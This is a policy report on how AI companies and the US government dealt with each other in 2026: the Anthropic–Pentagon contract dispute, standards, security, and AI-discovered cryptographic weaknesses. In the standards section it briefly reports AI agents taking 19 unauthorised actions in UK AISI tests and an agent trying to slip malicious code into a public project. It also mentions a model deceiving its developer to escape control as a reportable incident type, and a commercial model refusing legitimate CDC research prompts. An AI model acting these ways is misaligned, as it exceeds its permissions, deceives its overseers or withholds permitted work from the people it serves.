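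The two-way condition is only partly met. Companies have given officials models, comments on a draft and reports of accidents. In return, the government helped Anthropic to secure two models, and the order allows officials to share classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". Nobody has reported publicly how often they do. In Michael's warning system, as Stan describes it, companies send warnings to the government. The system would serve both better if officials also told other developers what had gone wrong, without naming the company that reported it if necessary.

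Most of the conversation has been about stopping models from repeating what they did last summer, with less attention to future questions. The science advisers' report could shift attention to those questions, since "model control and accountability" is a problem that grows as models improve. The accord's regular meetings on standards could also help if officials attend them.

By December, the dialogue between AI companies and the government had gone beyond emergency meetings but was not yet a lasting exchange. The best evidence that it has lasted would be a meeting in the spring of 2027, after the Force's 120 days are over, that Microsoft and Amazon attend even though there is no new accident to discuss.

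## When a contract had to settle a strategic question

Four days before Dario Amodei signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of War could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain as a risk to national security. The department, formerly the Department of Defense, had disagreed with the company over two possible uses of its AI model, Claude. The two sides tried to use the wording of a supply contract to settle the underlying question of how far a state may use AI to kill people and to watch its own citizens, and who should decide.

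### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors also built Claude into systems they sold to the government. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

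The department accepted those limits for more than a year. It gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and before March 2026 it had identified no supply-chain risk from the company. But in the autumn of 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the department 180 days to make every contract through which it bought AI permit "any lawful use".

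Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, traded drafts by email for three months. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces in part, he called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

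### What the government did, and what the courts made of it

| Measure | Effect | Position after the court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, some of them within six months | Blocked as retaliation for protected speech |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Military contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | Set aside, because Hegseth had no authority for it |
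| Designation under a 2010 law, 3 March | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | Set aside on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 law, 3 March | The department and its contractors may not use Claude in its systems | Upheld on 25 September by two votes to one |

Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, while the contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argued that Congress had not intended the laws Hegseth threatened to use as a way to force companies to accept terms they had rejected. The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

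On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her, and five months later she ruled against most of them. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's conduct supports that finding. He called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memo of 2 March, but on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

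The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law and took a different view of the department's motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who may commit sabotage, but the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who can manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer wants, however good their motive.

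The two courts can both be right about motive, because they were judging different acts. A dispute over military terms explains why the department would stop using Claude, but not why the Treasury and the federal housing regulator had to stop as well.

The Washington ruling matters more for future suppliers. Every developer shapes its models' behaviour through training, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. On the majority's reading, the main difference between a trusted supplier and a security risk seems to be whether the company accepts the Secretary's terms. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree or "risk being designated a national security threat".

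On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026). At the start of December, Anthropic was shut out of the department's systems but free to sell to the rest of the government.

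### Elected authority and the right to refuse

The department's case starts with who is accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but nobody elected the people who run Anthropic. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force. If each supplier adds its own limits, what soldiers may do will depend on whose software they use. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority put the argument in constitutional terms, writing that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

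Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael gave an example, saying that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for the company to answer a call.

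Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be terrible. A company that believes its product will fail at a task should be free not to sell it for that task. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that legislators never considered, so a limit to "lawful" use is a weak safeguard. Neither argument requires Anthropic to have any say over operations, and Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department.

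The reliability argument is the stronger of the two, because a developer has tested its model and knows things about it that a general does not. The surveillance argument is mostly political, though Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A developer has no special standing on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, but it can decline the work, as any other company can.

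In principle these positions are compatible, since a government can decide what its forces do and a company can decide what it sells. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The difficulty was that the military depended on Claude. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on it so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier's refusal disrupts an army far more once the product is helping to choose targets than before the army adopts it, so officials and Anthropic should have settled the limits before the military came to depend on Claude.

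### What rival companies accepted

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted that it was "rushed". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied sensitive uses to existing law and department policy. After staff protests and a user boycott, Altman published amendments on 2 March under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

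Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that this wording restrains anyone much. The government decides what is lawful, and the word "intentionally" may leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of another task.

But OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, where it can monitor use, update automatic filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. So in principle OpenAI could block a forbidden use as it happened, while Anthropic could only complain afterwards, if it found out. Yet it was Anthropic that Michael accused of being able to disable its software in the middle of an operation. The department later dropped that claim and relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions, which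 is a risk with any developer.

The evidence about xAI and Google is indirect. Hegseth's memo covered every AI contract, so both companies would have had to accept "any lawful use" by early July to keep selling to the department. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Altman told his staff he assumed xAI would in effect offer, "We'll do whatever you want," but that is a competitor's guess. Some Google employees publicly supported Anthropic and, with OpenAI employees, filed a brief supporting it, which shows disagreement among Google's staff but not what the company signed.

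### The draft clause for civilian agencies

By 10 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the buying for civilian agencies, had proposed a contract clause that would extend the "any lawful" purpose requirement to civilian purchases. The clause would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why an agency might want this kind of clause. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Scientists who study dangerous diseases need answers that a public chatbot may be right to withhold. But Anthropic and the CDC fixed most of the problem together, without such a clause.

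The draft is also very broad, because few laws require a model to refuse anything, so almost every safeguard a developer builds in could count as a discretionary policy. The argument from military authority doesn't easily extend to civilian agencies, because an office that processes benefit claims has no commander who needs an answer within seconds. If developers found a separate government model too expensive to maintain, the clause could weaken safeguards for everyone else.

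### Tillipman's argument, tested on the dispute

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Rules on military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies, and Tillipman thinks these agreements cannot substitute for law.

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so Anthropic's limits protected nobody once the department had another supplier. Another article in Lawfare also concludes that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. Still, Anthropic's refusal had some effect on OpenAI's contract. Altman added the surveillance wording after OpenAI's staff and customers had taken Anthropic's side.

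A contract also covers only what the buyer gets through it, and a model may reach the same user by several routes. The military got Claude both under Anthropic's own agreement and through Palantir, a contractor with separate terms. Anthropic's direct agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement outside the main federal purchasing rules, with no standard process for disputes. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic would cut the military off.

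Contract wording changed very fast in this dispute, and OpenAI rewrote key terms within days of announcing them. Legal remedies are slower. Tillipman explains that a federal contractor must normally keep working during a disagreement and claim money later, by which time the disputed surveillance or strike has already happened. Anthropic waited exactly six months for its first final judgment, even though the courts treated the case as urgent.

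Tillipman's last premise is that contracts are made without public debate or a vote. Hegseth set the policy in a memo, and Altman announced changes to surveillance terms on social media. The public debated the matter loudly, but only because the negotiations collapsed. If Anthropic had signed in February, few people would have heard of the clause. But the contracts did not stop Congress from legislating. It has imposed some reporting duties on military AI but hasn't decided which uses to forbid, so someone had to write terms in the meantime.

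### The lever that governments already hold

Tillipman's opponents would say this is a reason to use contracts better. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should use defence purchasing to govern military AI, because a buyer can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements before anyone builds the system. The buyer can also enforce those requirements by refusing to pay. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the Pentagon as the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, whose requirements can become informal rules well beyond the military.

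Hegseth's memo shows how quickly one official can act through purchasing. It gave every AI supplier to the department six months to change its terms, and no legislature has moved nearly as fast. But he used this power to remove limits, and his successor could reverse the policy just as quickly. Purchasing also needs capable staff. *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that the department's new AI strategy gives officials more discretion just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are reducing the number of people who would have to exercise it.

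Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask whom a term is meant to restrain. A department can usefully demand security tests, activity logs or a maximum error rate, because these terms constrain the product and the department wants them met. But bans on surveillance and autonomous killing restrain the department itself, which would have to enforce them against its own commanders. Because it can also decline to sign such bans or replace a supplier that insists on them, they belong in law.

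### Whether a standing exchange would have helped

Amodei and Michael wrote to each other for three months, and Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, so the problem was not a lack of contact. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but rejected them because he did not accept that a supplier should have a veto. More meetings would probably not have changed his mind, and technical discussion cannot settle who ought to decide.

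A standing exchange might well have prevented some of the damage, though. Michael's memo relied on what Lin called a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. The department and cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, so people who could have corrected the memo were already working with the model. If officials had met Anthropic's engineers regularly and reported to Michael, he would have found it harder to write that the company might switch Claude off during a battle.

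In regular talks, the two sides could also have dealt with the two disputed uses separately. They can test reliability, so they could have agreed on trials for autonomous weapons and ended the ban if a later model passed. That would have left the surveillance question, which they could have asked Congress to answer. Hegseth's own memo allowed until July for this, but his ultimatum allowed three days.

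This judgement concerns a single dispute, and no similar dispute went through a standing exchange, so there is nothing to compare it with. Hegseth may have wanted to make a public example regardless of what his engineers told him, and Lin read his announcement that way.

Meanwhile, other officials kept talking to Anthropic. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, and on the 17th Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Press reports at the time said the NSA, part of the Department of War, was beginning to use Mythos. Anthropic commented on the June order's framework, signed the Joint Commitment, and in October agreed to a discount for government buyers. Lin took the Mythos talks as evidence that nobody really thought the company was a saboteur. The talks also show that strategic dialogue can continue after a contract fails when different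 people conduct it.

That separation has since narrowed. Michael, who called Anthropic a hostile party in March, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and is building its warning system for developers. Anthropic's staff must decide how frankly to report accidents to him, and after this dispute other developers have reason to hesitate too. Before the system opens, Michael could reassure them by publishing a rule that the department will not use these reports in decisions about contracts or supply-chain risk.

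## Standards and security as subjects for dialogue

Even if officials promise never to use accident reports against a supplier, they and the developers still have to agree on what counts as an accident. A ministry could define the term in a supply contract, but that definition would cover only that supplier's work for that ministry. Technical standards and security raise many similar questions, where each side has information the other needs and the answer also has to apply to companies that don't sell to the government.

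### Four standards still to settle

| Topic | What the company knows | What the government knows | What they must decide | Why a purchase can't decide it | Forum in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capability | How its model performs with the safeguards off | Which weapons and attacks worry its agencies | Which tests to run, and what score calls for action | A buyer tests only what it buys | CAISI, UK AISI and the NSA's classified benchmark |
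| Contents of an audit | Where its controls have failed | What it would need to see before trusting a report | Scope, access and publication | One customer's checklist leaves the rest of the company unexamined | The Joint Commitment's working group; the EU code of practice |
| Identity of AI agents | How its agents log in and act | How the state checks who people are | What credential an agent carries, and who answers for it | The website an agent visits has no contract with its developer | NIST's agent standards initiative |
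| Classes of incident | What its agents did, and how close they came to harm | What other companies have reported | Categories, and how to count | Each customer would define incidents differently | The Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system; the EU code |

The result of a capability test depends heavily on how the tester runs it. Suppose two companies each have a model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a simulated break-in. If one company reports single attempts, it will publish 20%. If the other allows ten independent attempts, it will publish 89%, the chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A minister who compares these figures will think the second model is far more dangerous, even though both have the same success rate per attempt. Every capability threshold therefore depends on agreement about the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools.

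The EU and the United States set their thresholds differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anyone can read that rule and plan around it, but the amount of computing is a crude guide to a model's hacking ability. The American threshold is based on cyber skill itself, but it is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria.

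Companies also apply their own thresholds. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). That was a responsible decision, but OpenAI had written the threshold, made the finding and chosen the response. A rival with an equally capable model could have set its threshold higher and said nothing. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

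Standards for audits are even less developed. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment must hire external auditors by 31 December, but those auditors have no common standard to apply. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, but a company can be certified without anyone testing what its models can do. A useful audit standard would specify which internal models the auditor examines, whether the auditor may try to defeat the controls, and who may cut text from the report.

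Agent identity is a problem for the organizations that agents deal with. When an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the government needed to know that software had filled in the forms and whose software it was. An agent that logs in with its user's password looks the same as the user. An agent with its own credential could show who operates it, what that person has allowed it to do and when the permission expires, and the operator could cancel the credential if the agent misbehaved. The drawback is some loss of privacy, because a credential that identifies every agent also helps websites track the people behind them.

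Even counting incidents is hard. UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in its July tests, but they occurred in ten runs, and one agent took most of them in a single sustained effort. Depending on the counting rule, that is 19 incidents, ten, or fewer. A definition based on harm would also exclude near misses, including one of the year's most informative events, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project and a human refused it.

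### Who writes the rules

Companies are free to ignore guidance and standards from NIST and CAISI. Early in 2026, while CAISI was consulting on how to secure AI agents, NIST circulated a draft guide to automated benchmark tests and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, which matters for standards because companies will be slow to adopt a test whose reasoning they can't examine.

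In Europe, standards can have legal effect. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI. Once the European Commission has accepted one of the committee's standards, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 target for the first set, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules that depended on the standards. Those rules concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, so they would not settle how to test a frontier model.

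For frontier models, the EU relies on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the best example so far of a dialogue that produced rules backed by law. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The legal duties behind it took effect that August, and the AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The safety and security chapter requires a company to have outside evaluators test its riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

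The Frontier Model Forum is much less formal. Its members exchange warnings and write technical reports on safety practice, but companies outside the Forum have no say.

### Rivals in one room

Competition law forbids agreements between rivals to restrict competition. If six developers agree that none will release a model above some danger score until all six have built a particular safeguard, a competition authority may see this as sellers agreeing to hold back a product, even if the developers think of it as a safety rule. Exchanging information can also be a problem when it helps rivals coordinate, as sharing planned release dates or prices would. Warnings about new ways to defeat safeguards are mostly harmless.

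An official's presence does not make an agreement between companies about when to release a model legal. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme just because officials knew of it or tacitly approved it. American companies have some protection when they share cybersecurity information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law, and the information-sharing law of 2015 included an exemption. Neither clearly covers an agreement about release timing.

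The opposite worry is that the rivals will agree on standards that only they can meet. In 1980, when a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, American makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The plastic pipe lost by four votes, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield the largest of these manufacturers from antitrust liability. AI companies could get a similar result without recruiting voters. If the only people who understand a test work for five developers, they can write an audit standard designed for companies with a security department of several hundred, and a start-up will fail it however safe its model is. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

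Dividing the work would reduce both worries. Developers can jointly draft a testing method and publish it for comment. Officials, who don't compete with the developers, can set the score at which action is needed, and each company can decide alone when to release its models. The Super Intelligence Force is well placed to say what companies may share, because one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the Federal Trade Commission. Written advice from his agency and the Justice Department would help the Joint Commitment's signatories more than another general promise to cooperate.

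### Five security problems

| Topic | What the company knows | What the government knows | What they must decide | Why a purchase can't decide it | Forum in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Who can copy them, and where the defences are thin | How foreign intelligence services break in | How strong protection must be, and who pays | A theft harms people who are not customers | No dedicated one |
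| Foreign theft | Odd log-ins, job applicants and bulk queries | Which groups are trying, and what they have taken | What secret intelligence to share, and with whom | A warning is needed even where there is no sale | Classified briefings under the June order |
| Incident reporting | What happened, and when staff noticed | Whether others have seen the same thing | Deadline, recipient and protection for candour | A clause reaches only incidents that touch the buyer | The Force's planned warning system; the EU code; California's SB 53 |
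| Models used only inside companies | What they can do, and what work they already do | What those abilities mean for national security | When to tell the government about a model nobody can buy | There is no product | Voluntary testing by CAISI and the NSA; SB 53 |
| Software flaws | Flaws its models have found | Which vital services run the software | Who hears first, and which flaws to fix first | The software's owner is not a party | The Gold Eagle clearinghouse |

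#### Weights and foreign theft

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the company can never get them back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection, from a first that stops amateurs to a fifth that would withstand the best-resourced states at their most determined. RAND doubted that companies could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. That help would consist largely of secrets about how those states operate, which is a good reason for dialogue.

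Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among the June order's stated aims. But none of the measures in Cooley's summary sets a security standard for model weights. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal that would create a forum for discussing one. The government would designate AI as critical infrastructure, like power or water, and CISA would lead the protection of models and data centres. CISA would be a sensible choice, but it is not part of the Super Intelligence Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warning that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

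#### Reporting incidents

On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the July attack on Hugging Face and said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission is useful to other developers, but they could have benefited from it more if it had come several weeks earlier.

The Force has demanded prompt reports without setting a deadline. A company that signs the EU code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. California's SB 53 also covers some events that injure no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company that operates in both places could easily owe two reports in different formats about the same incident. Officials could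 fix that by agreeing on one form.

#### Models that never leave the building

Most rules start to apply when a company releases a model, though it may already have used the model internally for months. SB 53 is an exception because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name its sources, the models or the reasons. If the account is right, officials have solved the problem of getting access to models but are not properly accountable for how they use it. Trump's June order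 disclaims any authority to require a licence, so it is hard to see what a company could appeal against if officials privately told it to wait.

#### Gold Eagle

The June order, as published on the White House website, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late.

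The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. AI has made this work more urgent. If five developers scan the same free software library with their models, its volunteer maintainers may receive five reports of the same bug and hundreds of false alarms. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes officials' fear that attackers will use the same models against banks, hospitals and energy networks before anyone has sorted the reports.

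At launch the administration had not decided which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle also can't order anyone to fix a flaw. A list of unrepaired flaws in the country's hospitals would be valuable to any attacker, so the administration should have settled data protection first. The programme could still be modestly useful. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

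### The cryptographic weaknesses

Gold Eagle deals with coding errors, which programmers can correct. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought the government a problem that had no software patch.

Public-key encryption lets two computers with no prior contact establish a shared secret over an open network. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but were thought to be impractically slow to reverse. The two most common kinds are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics, but moving everyone to them takes years.

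#### From open publication to a week of alarm

In July, Anthropic freely published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In September, Pimpale warned the public in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might break the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption.

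By then the companies were already talking to officials. VandeHei reports that, in conversations dating back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that the relevant mathematics was progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

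On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" but posing no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance also told them to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Two days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a separate result on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes, which outside experts judged impractical as an attack.

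None of the agencies named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, posted one short statement late on 3 December that did not seem to address the private findings. Outsiders pieced together hints instead. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that a popular elliptic curve, P-256, was "broken".

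Cryptographers may call a cipher broken when an attack is still far from practical, so the word alarms the public more than it should. Breaking P-256 by the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that needed only 2¹¹⁰ would be about 260,000 times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 41 million years to complete it. A finding can therefore be a serious break without being an immediate threat. Nobody outside could tell whether this finding was an immediate threat, and bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

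#### The reported pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too, adding that Anthropic's work had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November (cited in Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

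These reports rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. But several news organisations described much the same request, so the NSA probably asked for something the companies understood as a pause, even if the agency might not call it that.

#### The joint statement

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

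The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. They did not mention a pause but cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

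The White House promoted the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the preceding days. The next day, Sam Altman went further than the joint statement, saying on a podcast that the government was right that such decisions were its to make.

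#### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician, won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objected to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. A government also can't assume that mathematics will stay within its borders or inside a few laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

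The best reply draws on the officials' fear of theft. If a company can't protect its findings from a foreign intelligence service, that service may steal each new attack the company discovers, and a rival that would have needed a year to find the attack gets it in a week. In that case, it is quite reasonable for the company to stop work for a month while it secures its computers.

An open-ended pause is much harder to defend. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On those figures, a rival that kept working would have closed about two-thirds of the gap, although general model quality is an imperfect guide to progress in code-breaking. A broad pause could also stop testing that the NSA should want to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic skills partly to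 learn what the models can do before release. Without those tests, they might sell a model without knowing that it could break codes.

Secrecy also carries a risk, which the mathematician Michele Mosca expressed as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. The data is safe only if x + y is less than z, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years, and which needs three years to change its systems, is safe only if the break is more than 13 years away. Every month that officials delay a warning adds a month to y.

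### Terms that an earlier agreement would have needed

The July publications showed that the models could do this kind of work, and private conversations began in the summer, so the companies and the government had some time to agree on rules before the worst week. The middle column below describes the public record, and the last column suggests a term for each problem.

| Question | What happened | A possible term |
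|---|---|---|
| Which findings must a company report? | Each company used its own judgement | Any attack that makes a widely used algorithm cheaper to break by a stated factor |
| Who hears first? | The NSA and CAISI; NIST did not seem to address the findings in public | The NSA and NIST's cryptographers, on the same day |
| Who checks the result? | Not public | A standing panel of outside cryptographers, including some from allied countries |
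| What does a pause cover? | Reports range from a full halt to a small supervised team | The search for new attacks, but not pre-release tests or work on defences |
| When does it end? | No public date | After 30 days, unless a named official renews it in writing |
| What does the public learn? | No agency or AI company named an algorithm | The affected algorithms and a date to replace them, but not the method |
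| Who speaks? | Agencies, companies and officials issued six statements in four days | NIST, on behalf of everyone |
| Who may trade? | Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares rose | Nobody with advance knowledge, until publication |

The panel matters because some results are hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, whereas the AES result was subtler. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem is the one intended.

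The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and giving NIST an equal place would help with that conflict of interest. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, but an agency that had been secretly using a flaw would have a reason not to disclose it. Soghoian also wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it in public.

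Naming an algorithm gives attackers a clue about where to look, but the NSA had already given them one by publishing a list of methods to remove. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the hidden attack might concern 256-bit elliptic curves. A capable foreign service could have made the same inference by the end of the week, while an ordinary hospital still didn't know which of its systems to replace first.

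The rules the NSA is considering answer only some of these questions. According to Reuters, people in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would get a "first look" at important findings, and companies would limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Clearances would also shut out many of the foreign experts at American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources said some of these experts could lose the right to read their own work if the government classified it.

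## Long-term planning and the role of investors

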